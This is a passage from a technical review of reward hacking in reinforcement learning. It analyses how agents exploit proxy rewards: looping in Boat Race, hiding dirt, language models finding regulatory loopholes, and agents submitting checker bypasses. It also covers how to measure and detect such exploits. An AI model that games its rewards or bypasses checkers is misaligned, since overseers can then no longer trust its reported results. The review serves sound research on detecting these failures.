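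In episodes with a fixed end, the leftover term γⁿφ(sₙ) depends on where the agent stops, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode to keep the shaping neutral.

Discounting can also mislead readers. Suppose a study trains with γ = 0.99 but reports undiscounted returns, as most do. The robot stepping between 10 m and 9 m would add 1.09 − 0.90 = 0.19 to its reported proxy return on each round trip, or 9.5 points in 100 steps, and a reader might mistake this for gaming. Reporting the shaping reward separately from the original reward prevents this.

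A loop that does give reward has a finite value under discounting. With γ = 0.99, an endless loop that gives 1 point every second step is worth about 50 points. If finishing the task ends the episode, the discounted reward for finishing must be higher than that for the agent to prefer finishing to looping.

### Ways to count revisits

Several counts could show whether a trained agent uses such loops. The table gives each count for the looper, which starts in the cell outside its station.

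| Count | Definition | Looper |
|---|---|---|
| All revisits | Entries into any cell that the agent has already occupied in the episode | 19 |
| Rewarded revisits | Revisits that pay proxy reward again | 9 |
| Distinct cells per step | Number of different cells occupied, divided by steps | 2/20 = 0.1 |
| Longest repeated cycle | Longest unbroken stretch in which the agent repeats one closed path | A 2-step path, 10 times |
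| Visit timeline | The step, cell and reward of every entry | Enters the station at steps 1, 3, 5, …, 19 |

The looper's 19 revisits consist of nine returns to the station and ten returns to the cell outside. This total treats the starting cell as visited from the outset. Otherwise it would be 18, so a study has to state whether it follows this convention. It also has to state whether staying put counts as a revisit. Under the definition here it does not, because only entering a cell counts.

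Of these, only the timeline shows when a loop began. The patroller that finishes its round in 12 steps and then steps in and out of the last station gets the same proxy return as the looper. But its first rewarded revisit comes at step 14, when it has already visited all six stations, while the looper's comes at step 3.

### The Boat Race gridworld

Boat Race, from the suite by Leike and colleagues, is the standard small environment for this kind of exploit. It reduces the CoastRunners game to a circular track on a grid. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's clockwise direction, and loses 1 point per step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

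The designers want the boat to complete laps as quickly as possible, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one arrow tile. Both algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained, A2C and Rainbow, learned to do this, as did some of the language models trained on the same task. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that this isn't an equally valid way to earn reward, and it can't know that from the visible reward alone.

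The hidden score distinguishes laps from back-and-forth movement because it is the boat's total clockwise motion minus its total counter-clockwise motion. A step back cancels a step forward, while the steps of a lap all count in the same direction.

The counts in the next table are derived from the rules for a ring of eight cells, with an arrow on every second cell. Both boats start on a cell without an arrow. The hidden score goes up by 1 for each clockwise step and down by 1 for each step back.

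| | Boat that completes laps | Boat that goes back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Visible return | 50 | 50 |
| Hidden score | 100 | 0 |
| All revisits | 93 | 99 |
| Rewarded revisits | 46 | 49 |
| Distinct cells | 8 | 2 |
| Length of repeated cycle | 8 | 2 |

Neither revisit count is much use here, because a boat that races as intended completes twelve laps of the track. It therefore revisits cells nearly as often as the reward-gaming boat, and is rewarded for doing so nearly as often. The number of distinct cells visited and the length of the cycle clearly separate the two boats.

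The cycle test has the same difficulty, since a lap is also a closed path. A lap earns (4 × 3) − 8 = 4 points and the back-and-forth path earns 3 − 2 = 1, so both earn positive proxy reward. To find the fault, a designer also has to add up the hidden true reward around each cycle. It is 8 for a lap and 0 for the back-and-forth path, so only the back-and-forth path earns proxy reward but no true reward.

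Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward isn't potential-shaped. That explains why going back and forth earns points, but a reward made only of undiscounted potential differences between cells would give no points for laps either. A simpler fix would be to deduct 3 points when the boat backs off an arrow tile. Each back-and-forth trip would then lose 2 points, and a lap would still earn 4.

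### Revisits that an honest agent needs

Many tasks require some backtracking. Suppose the six patrol stations are dead-end rooms along a corridor. After each of the first five rooms, the patroller has to step back into a corridor cell it has already occupied, so even a flawless round includes at least five revisits, none of which gives proxy reward.

A revisit count therefore means little without the count for a reference policy that does the task properly in the same layout, from the same starting cell and for the same number of steps. The looper makes 19 revisits and the patroller five, but rewarded revisits give a cleaner comparison here because the looper makes nine and the patroller none. Where an agent that does the task properly also earns reward by returning, as in Boat Race, the study should count cycles that give proxy reward but no true reward. The boat that goes back and forth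 completes 50 of these in an episode, and the boat that completes laps has none.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Marklund and colleagues explain why agents in some environments get stuck partway through a task. A proxy often rewards a useful intermediate step as if it were valuable in itself, either because a designer shaped the reward that way or because a model learned it from human choices. They say this is dangerous when the agent can't visit the truly rewarding states often but can easily keep revisiting a state that leads to them and has little value of its own.

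The model has three states. In the first, the agent waits, with a small chance ε of moving on at each step. The second is a stepping stone with a true reward of −1. The third is the goal, worth M, from which the agent returns to the waiting state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 points of true reward per step. If the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone M/20, or 5 points, moving on averages about 1.03 points of proxy reward per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. An agent trained on this proxy would stay there and earn a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

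Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key that would complete the level and end the game, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward but no game points. Marklund and colleagues reinterpret these results and do not test their two conditions in new experiments. Their theorem covers only the three-state model.

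An agent that moves left and right in Private Eye would revisit a place at almost every step, while an agent that stays on the ladder in the other game would have no revisits because it never leaves. A study should therefore report the longest time an agent stays in one place alongside its revisits.

### Summed and maximum reward in robot safety testing

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, found a loop in a task where collisions were the aim. To expose faults in the controller of a factory transport robot, they trained an agent to steer a simulated worker into situations where the robot would hit the worker. The agent scored between 100 and 200 points for a collision. While the robot was moving without contact, the agent scored e⁻ᵈ per step, where d is the distance between the worker and the robot. It scored nothing when the robot was stationary.

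When the reward was the sum of these scores, the agent often learned to avoid the collision. The worker walked in front of the robot until its laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepped away so the robot would restart, and repeated this until the 30-second limit. Each step at d = 1 scores 0.37, but without discounting, about 270 such steps add up to the score of the mildest collision. The behaviour stalled some simulations completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended a run if the worker lingered in the scanner's range, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

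They then changed the reward to the single highest score in the run, given at the end. Repeating a moderately risky situation could no longer increase the reward, and they found no reward hacking in those runs. The agent also did better at its real task, finding more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 of 27 with the summed reward.

This is good evidence that the summation caused the looping, although it comes from only one robot and one controller, as Huck and colleagues stress. The size of the effect is less certain because they didn't report how often the worker repeated the trick. As confirmation, they report that computing time fell by 19 to 61 percent. But it also fell by 19 to 29 percent in the three set-ups where the robot had no laser scanner, so ending the stop-and-restart trick can't explain the whole drop. A count of emergency stops per run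 would have measured the effect directly.

A maximum suits a search for one dangerous event, but it would be useless for the patrol robot, which would earn as much for visiting one station as for six.

### Coverage efficiency

Navigation researchers have a measure close to distinct cells per step. *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots on tasks that include finding a way out of a building and reaching a goal in the street. It defines coverage efficiency as the number of different 1 m cells a robot visits divided by the distance it travels in metres. Retracing a path adds distance but no new cells, so it lowers the figure.

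Coverage efficiency fell for every method and task after the robots left the building. The largest drop, from 1.26 to 0.81, was for the model UniNaVid when it searched for places such as restaurants. Wu and colleagues observed robots rotating in place and moving back and forth outdoors, and they attribute the drop to a failure to adapt to larger spaces.

Coverage efficiency captures only part of that behaviour. Rotating on the spot adds no distance, so it doesn't lower the score. Longer routes score lower even without revisits. A robot that starts in the middle of a cell and travels 2 m straight along a row visits three cells and scores 1.5, while one that travels 20 m visits 21 cells and scores 1.05. If the outdoor stretches were longer than the indoor ones, some of the drop came from their length.

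None of this is reward gaming. Wu and colleagues ran the models without training them on the benchmark, and nothing suggests that the robots earned reward for going back and forth. They were probably lost. A low coverage figure is evidence of gaming only when revisiting the same ground also earns proxy reward. Better coverage also didn't always mean more success. On the place-finding task, a model called LongNav-R1 had slightly higher coverage efficiency than UniNaVid (0.65 against 0.62) but reached its goal in 6.5 percent of episodes, compared with 11.4 percent for UniNaVid.

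### Exploits without loops

Some exploits involve no revisits. In the cleaning gridworld, for instance, Osei's hand-coded exploiter simply conceals the dirt it is standing on.

In Tomato Watering, an agent that waters the tomatoes has more revisits than one that exploits the bucket. Each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, so it stays wet for about 33 steps on average, and the watering agent has to keep returning to it. The exploiting agent walks to one cell and stays there. A study that treated a high revisit count as a sign of gaming would therefore misclassify both agents.

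### What counts as the same place

A revisit is easy to recognise in a small gridworld, but in larger environments what counts as one depends on how the researchers describe the state. If the description includes the number of steps taken, no state occurs twice, so every agent has zero revisits. Screen images have the same problem when they show a running score or a clock. The circling bicycle may never return to exactly the same position, speed and angle, and Huck and colleagues' worker meets the robot a little further along its route each time.

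Dividing the floor into cells, as Wu and colleagues do, solves part of this problem but makes the count depend on cell size. With 1 m cells, a robot that moves back and forth over 60 cm inside one cell has no revisits, while a robot that wavers by 5 cm across the border between two cells has a new revisit at every crossing. Researchers can avoid the second error by counting a return only after the robot has moved some minimum distance away, and they can repeat the count with larger and smaller cells to see whether the result holds.

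Counting rewarded events is often easier. The patrol robot's door sensors already record every entry, whatever the size of the cells, and a game can log each target the boat hits. To count rewarded revisits from these records, researchers need only identify which station or target produced each reward.

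## Explaining the whole gap with counts of exploits

A count of revisits or collisions shows that something went wrong, but not whether it accounts for the whole gap between the two returns. In the patrol example, readers can check this with a formula:

proxy return − true return = rewarded revisits + 2 × collisions.

The proxy return counts first visits and rewarded revisits, and the true return counts first visits minus 2 points per collision. Subtracting the true return from the proxy return cancels the first visits and leaves the rewarded revisits plus 2 points per collision.

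| Robot | Proxy − true | Rewarded revisits | 2 × collisions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looper | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rammer | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak agent | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula also works for a robot that both loops and crashes. Suppose a robot has a gap of 9, five rewarded revisits and two collisions. The revisits account for 5 points of the gap and the collisions for 4. Only the revisits raised the robot's proxy return, so the 4 points from collisions are a side effect.

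### When the counts don't add up

In a real study, the counted events may not explain the whole gap. Suppose a patrol robot learns to trip a door sensor ten times by rolling up to the threshold without going in. Its proxy return is 10 and its true return is 0, with no revisits or collisions. The remainder of 10 is the only sign of an exploit that nobody has identified.

A remainder can also come from faulty records. In the earlier case with broken door sensors, the gap was 0 despite three rewarded revisits, so the remainder was −3, which matches the three entries the sensors missed. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average, so researchers should also compute the remainder for each episode.

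Another possible cause is that the reward counts the same event twice. *HERALD* (2026) examines a reward for AI agents that search for documents and cite them. The reward subtracts 0.55 times a general "hacking rate", which is the average of seven yes-or-no flags. One version also subtracts 1.2 points for an event that already sets one of those flags. Each such event therefore lowers the reward by 1.2 + 0.55/7 = 1.279 points, so multiplying the count by 1.2 would leave 0.079 points per event unexplained.

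Counts of exploits can't explain every gap. In Boat Race, a boat that completes laps properly still has a gap of −50, because the two rewards measure ordinary progress differently. The formula there would also need terms for legitimate behaviour.

### Osei's cleaning gridworld

Osei built an environment in which such a formula holds by design. A cleaning robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. At each of 40 steps it can move, vacuum, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. It can carry only one unit of dirt, which it empties by vacuuming in the bin's cell.

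The proxy reward imitates a cheap sensor that counts cells that look clean, including those where a rug hides the dirt. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt the robot puts in the bin. Covering dirt and vacuuming it raise the sensor reading equally, so the proxy gives the robot no reason to go to the bin.

Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. The exploiter, which covers any dirt it stands on, finished with an average proxy reading of 24.0 and a true return of 0.0. The honest policy, which takes dirt to the bin, finished with nearly the same proxy reading, 23.9, but a true return of 3.6.

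Osei then trained two agents on one fixed layout. Both were deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the future reward from each action. They learned from changes in the sensor reading, with potential-based shaping to guide them towards dirt and, when loaded, towards the bin. After 500 episodes, the baseline agent covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Its final proxy reading was 23 and its true return was 0.

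Osei gave the constrained agent a penalty of 1 each time it covered dirt and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Training subtracted twice the total penalty from the reward. After 800 episodes, the agent covered no dirt and delivered two units, for a final proxy reading of 23 and a true return of 2.

The cost may not be the only cause of the improvement. Half of the constrained agent's training data came from demonstrations by the honest policy. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the true return fell back towards the baseline's. Osei describes the demonstrations only as part of the fix, so the baseline presumably trained without them. The comparison can't separate the demonstrations' effect from that of the cost or the 300 extra episodes.

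### The identity and its proof

Osei's formula is

proxy gain = true return + cost,

where the proxy gain is the sum of the changes in the sensor reading over the episode, or the final reading minus the starting one. The proof goes through everything that can happen to one unit of dirt.

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy gain | True return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
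| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy gain equals the true return plus the cost, so the same is true of the episode totals. Osei's proof sketch omits the last row, which doesn't change the totals because it contains only zeros.

The proof requires each unit to end up in exactly one row. If the robot could cover a unit of dirt, vacuum it from under the rug later and deliver it, that unit would add 1 each to the proxy gain, the true return and the cost, and the formula would fail. Osei warns that the identity may not carry over to environments where one action can both help and harm the true objective, or where the robot can handle several units at once.

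Osei also derives a guarantee that the true return is at least the proxy gain minus K if a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K. The experiments don't use such a limit, and one suggested way to enforce it, ending the episode after K gaming events, could fail. With K = 1, a robot that is already carrying dirt could cover another patch, which would end the episode. The proxy gain and the cost would both be 2, and the true return would be 0, although the guarantee requires at least 1. To prevent this, the limit would have to count a load as soon as the robot picks it up.

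### Checking Osei's results against the identity

The grid has 25 cells, of which four start dirty and one is the bin, so the sensor reads 20 at the start. An idle robot would therefore get 83 percent of the maximum reading of 24. Subtracting the true return from the final reading gives a gap of 20.3 for the honest policy and 24.0 for the exploiter. Also subtracting the starting reading reduces these gaps to 0.3 and 4.0, as does Wahi's correction with an idle robot as the starting policy.

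The offset arises because Osei's results tables put the last value of a sensor beside a running total of deliveries. Adding up the sensor reading over all 40 steps would be worse. An idle robot would get 800 points out of a possible 960. The sum would also depend heavily on timing, because dirt covered on the first step would count 40 times and dirt covered on the last step only once, whereas the gain counts each unit of dirt once.

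The next table applies the identity to all four policies. The cover counts for the hand-coded policies follow from their rules. The last column is the gain minus both the true return and the covers.

| Policy | Final reading | Gain over 20 | True return | Covers | Carried at the end (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 24.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
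| Baseline | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Constrained | 23 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The honest policy's remaining 0.3 comes from roughly six of its 20 runs, in which it ran out of time with dirt on board. It wasn't gaming the reward, but the cost is the same whether the robot runs out of time to deliver the dirt or was never going to deliver it.

The baseline's figures appear to be inconsistent. Osei reports a final reading of 23 with a proxy gain of 2 and a cost of 2, but a rise from 20 to 23 is a gain of 3. A different starting reading can't explain this, because the constrained agent also finished at 23 on the same layout and Osei gives its gain as 3. If the reading of 23 is correct, the baseline must also have picked up a unit that it never delivered, and its cost was 3. This would fit Osei's claim that the baseline found two ways to game the sensor, since the two covers alone account for a cost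 of 2. If the gain of 2 is correct, the final reading should be 22. Osei says the code is public, so someone could settle the question by rerunning the baseline and logging every pickup.

The constrained agent's numbers are consistent with each other, but they seem to contradict the text. The agent had a cost of 1 without covering anything, so it must have ended the episode carrying dirt. Of the four units, it delivered two, was holding one and had left one alone. Osei writes that the final policy was entirely free of abandonment. The results table lists only cover actions, so a reader of the table alone would miss the unit the agent was still holding.

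The agent may still have had an incentive to hold on to dirt. The penalty of 2 is larger than the 1 point gained by picking the dirt up, but Osei trained with a discount factor of 0.95, so a penalty that comes 14 or more steps after the pickup is discounted to less than 1 point. The network's input also has no clock, so the agent couldn't tell when the episode was about to end. Osei instead attributes the missing deliveries to leftover back-and-forth movement near the edges of the grid. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

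None of this changes the main result that the baseline delivered nothing and the constrained agent delivered two units. But that result comes from one preprint, one layout and one final run of each agent, so it shows that the gaming and the fix can happen, but not how often.

### Why a list of known exploits goes out of date

Osei could list every outcome because the robot has only six actions. In larger environments, researchers often write their counters after watching an agent cheat, so the counters measure the exploits that agent used. A patrol designer who had seen only the robots that loop and ram would count revisits and collisions, and the robot that trips sensors from the threshold would get a perfect record on both.

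Closing known loopholes can make this problem worse. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained language models in simulated regulatory settings, such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and added new rules to block the loopholes the models found. In five environments, the study extended training from 10 to 100 rounds. Scores mostly peaked early, but the models kept finding loopholes until the end. Later outputs often used the same underlying exploit while appearing to comply with the wording of the new rules. A count of exploits based on that wording would have shown a decline in cheating.

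*SearchArt* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, adds newly discovered hacks to its audit instructions after each experiment. This is sensible, but an audit with a longer list will tend to find more hacks even if the agents haven't changed. Before comparing two experiments, researchers should audit the older one again with the current list.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in text games so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent uses one. The count is exact for the planted exploits, but an agent with a count of zero may still have used others.

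*SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 1,300 runs in which AI agents worked on very long software tasks. In 132 of them, the agent submitted work containing a clear bypass of the checker, but none of those runs received any reward. These attempts are informative about the agents, but they would explain none of a gap between proxy and true return. The audit also detects only exploits that leave traces, so its rates are lower bounds.

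*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling different kinds of exploit into a single rate. This matters in practice for the patrol formula, because nine revisits and three collisions make 12 events but account for 15 points of the gap. The event total also doesn't show which robots caused the revisits and which caused the collisions.

### Logs of reward terms and trajectories

Researchers can count a newly discovered exploit in old experiments only if they kept enough data. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends logging the full text of every attempt, along with its tool calls, total reward, each term of the reward, and flags for errors such as cut-off answers. The log should also record the version of the reward code, because the same text may score differently after the code changes.

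The reward for Verma's search agent added bonuses for citing evidence, keeping costs down and avoiding repeated searches to a score for correct answers. During training the bonuses improved and the total looked healthy, while the share of exactly correct answers fell. The total alone didn't show which terms the agent was exploiting, so the separate terms matter. Verma also advises checking how much each term contributes, since a term with a small weight can still have a large effect. A term with a weight of 0.1 that ranges from 0 to 50 can move the total by 5 points, while a term with a weight of 1 that ranges from 0 to 1 can move it by only 1.

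Some standard environments report the terms of the reward separately. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a simulated running task, the reward is a forward-speed term minus a penalty for large actions, and the environment returns both parts at every step. A later version renamed the speed term, according to the foundation's list of changes, so a logging script written for the old name could fail or record nothing. Checking that the logged terms add up to the proxy return would catch this before anyone tried to explain the gap.

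*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a larger set of checks, which its developers ran every one to three days on 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions. They looked for impossible records, such as a session with two final results, and for signs of known exploits, such as an agent reading the grader's files. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually came from an agent giving a constant answer. Finally, they reconstructed the agent's work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did. This step doesn't depend on a list of known exploits, so it can find new ones.

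Storing everything may be too expensive, and Verma suggests keeping full logs for evaluations and a sample for training. But a sample can easily miss a rare exploit. If ten training episodes contain it and the study logs one episode in 100 at random, the logs have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the ten. The counts and reward terms take up little space, so a study can keep those for every episode and sample only the full trajectories.

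The trajectories still need interpretation. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses a language model to sort suspicious high-scoring runs into reward hacking, mistakes by the judge, errors in the environment and overly lenient scoring rules. Any of the four could leave the same part of the gap unexplained, but only reward hacking is something the agent did.

Even a complete set of counts may not show why an agent behaved as it did. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, uses a gridworld where the agent is meant to avoid pits. When the reward for falling into a pit was +5, the best policy was still to avoid the pits, but an agent that hadn't trained enough fell in anyway. At +20, the best policy was to jump into the nearest pit, and the agent learned it in all ten training runs. The developers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking. A count of falls would look the same in both cases, and the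 developers could tell them apart only by calculating the best policy for each reward.

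## Which training runs and checkpoints the figures come from

The undertrained agent that fell into pits would have avoided them with more practice, so the number of falls depends on how long it had trained when they were counted. Proxy and true returns also depend on training time, as well as on which training runs a study reports and which algorithm produced them.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers usually save copies of a policy (checkpoints) at intervals during training. If a paper gives only one proxy return and one true return for a training run, they come from a checkpoint the researchers chose. The made-up figures below are for a patrol robot that trains on the proxy reward and never collides.

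| Training steps | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 | 7 | 6 |
| 300,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 400,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 9 | 1 |

The robot learns to patrol, then learns that stepping in and out of one station gives a higher proxy return. If the researchers pick the checkpoint with the best true return, they report (7, 6) and the robot appears to do its job perfectly. But a designer who had only the door sensors could not have found that checkpoint, because the proxy return was still rising. Choosing by true return shows how good a policy the run contained, but not which policy the designer would have ended up with.

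Choosing by proxy return gives (10, 1). This uses only information the designer would have, and it exposes the gaming.

Reporting only the last checkpoint gives (9, 1), which also looks bad but omits the peak. Another robot might have gone from (1, 1) to (9, 1) without ever visiting a second station. Stopping early would have helped the first robot but not the second, and readers can't distinguish the two if they see only the last checkpoint.

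If training had stopped at 200,000 steps, all three rules would have given (7, 6) and the study would have found almost nothing wrong. A study should therefore report both returns for every checkpoint it evaluated, the length of training, and the rule for choosing any headline figure.

Picking the best of several noisy measurements also tends to inflate the result, because the highest one has probably been raised by error. With ten equally good checkpoints and a standard error of 0.5, the highest measured return will be about 0.77 too high on average. If researchers choose the checkpoint by proxy return, this error can create a gap between the measured proxy and true returns. They can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and measuring both returns on another.

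*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports a case where the choice of checkpoint changed a published comparison. The published result for CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, was its best score from ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored CURL's baseline, DER, the same way, DER did far better than the published CURL result.

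### Curves of true reward against optimisation

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the "gold", or true, reward. In each pair of answers, this model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

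They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas described its change from the start:

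best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later loss. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

A study can report only the part of the curve that its optimization reaches. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.90 at n = 10, 1.18 at n = 100, 1.25 at n = 1,000 and 1.16 at n = 60,000. A study that stopped at 1,000 samples would report steady improvement.

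Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the fits describe the fall in true reward but not the gap between proxy and true reward.

Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, meaning they were more robust to optimisation. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance and had nearly the same gap, whereas Pan and colleagues found that larger networks gamed their proxies more. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

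The choice of horizontal axis also affects the comparison. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so at equal KL divergence it seemed slower both to improve and to over-optimise. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. They conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how much different methods have optimised.

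Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. At a given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so the gap between the scores widened although the answers were no worse. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

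The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment would not detect a policy that scores well on it but gives answers people dislike.

### Later work on the curves

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. These methods have no separate proxy model's score to plot, so the curves show the fall in quality but not a gap between two scores.

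Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

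When the amount of data limits improvement, collecting more helps only a little. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.55, so a hundred times as much data gives about 25 percent more improvement. This formula describes how much gain the data can support, and it levels off where the earlier curves turn down. A distance that is safe for a proxy trained on plenty of data may be too large for one trained on little, so a study should report both the distance and the amount of data.

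Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

| Name | True reward under weak selection | True reward under strong selection |
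|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

A study that tests only weak selection can't distinguish the first two outcomes from each other, or the last two. Although the theorem is named for the inevitability of reward hacking, it allows for steady improvement in true return. It applies to choosing among finished answers, not to reinforcement learning runs, in which true return could rise and fall several times between widely spaced checkpoints.

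In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that was wrong only about the 5 percent of answers it scored highest. From about n = 50, softening the selection gave roughly 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n. Such a small flaw can matter because 50 random answers have a 92 percent chance of including at least one from the top 5 percent. However, their method for finding the best strength of selection needs some true reward scores, which a designer would also need to choose a checkpoint by true return.

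### How large the drop is and how often it occurs

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) rescales returns so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then measures the fall as the "normalised drop height", which is the highest true return reached during optimisation minus the true return at the end. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the text counts positive values as drops.) With −40 as the worst possible return, as before, the patrol run's fall from 6 to 1 is a drop of 0.11, the same as the looper's normalised regret.

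"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested small gridworlds, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped ones. For each environment, it drew a true reward and a second reward at random and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. It computed the policies by value iteration and increased the optimisation pressure by allowing less and less randomness in the policy. True return dropped as the pressure increased in 19.3 percent of experiments. A weak learning algorithm can't explain these drops, because value iteration uses complete knowledge of the environment.

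Nobody designed these proxies, so the 19.3 percent figure doesn't estimate how often a designer's proxy will fail. It also counts any drop in true return, however small, and misses gaming that causes no drop. For example, the robot that never learned to visit a second station had a true return of 1 throughout training, so its drop is zero.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops through the visit counts that determine a policy's return. The possible visit counts form a shape with flat faces. Optimisation moves through this shape in the direction that raises proxy return fastest, and it has to turn when it reaches a face. The first direction may raise both returns, while the new one raises proxy return but lowers true return. True return can therefore rise for a while and then suddenly fall, even though neither reward has changed.

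### One reward under several algorithms and layouts

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how far results depend on the learning algorithm. In their gridworld, an agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The agent can't eat while thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

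In one study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of them submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that its best policy did worse than it should in at least one layout. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

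One participant's reward gave 0.5 points for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy was to go and eat when the food was close, but to stay by the water and go hungry when it was far away. A study that used only the layout with nearby food would have missed this flaw.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68 percent of the experts, 15 of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. They counted an expert as having overfitted if he or she had discarded a reward that did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. They didn't use the participants' own algorithms for this test, so someone who had just chosen badly would also count as having overfitted.

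Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained four algorithms on each of more than a hundred rewards that the participants had written, all of which encoded the task in the easy layouts. For most pairs of algorithms, how well a reward did with one was almost unrelated to how well it did with the other.

In the most extreme case, the same reward produced an average total true score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C. Repeating the comparison with 30 runs each gave averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large but had shrunk by almost half, as expected when the most extreme of many results is selected and repeated. These totals cover the whole of training, so slow learning lowers them and they don't show how good the final policies were.

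A gap between proxy and true return that is found with one algorithm may not be a property of the reward. Before attributing the gap to the reward, researchers should train at least one other algorithm on it and vary the discount factor. In a small environment, they can also compute the best policy directly. If the gap appears with only one algorithm, the agent's behaviour is still real, but the paper should attribute it to the combination of reward and algorithm.

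### A control trained on the true reward

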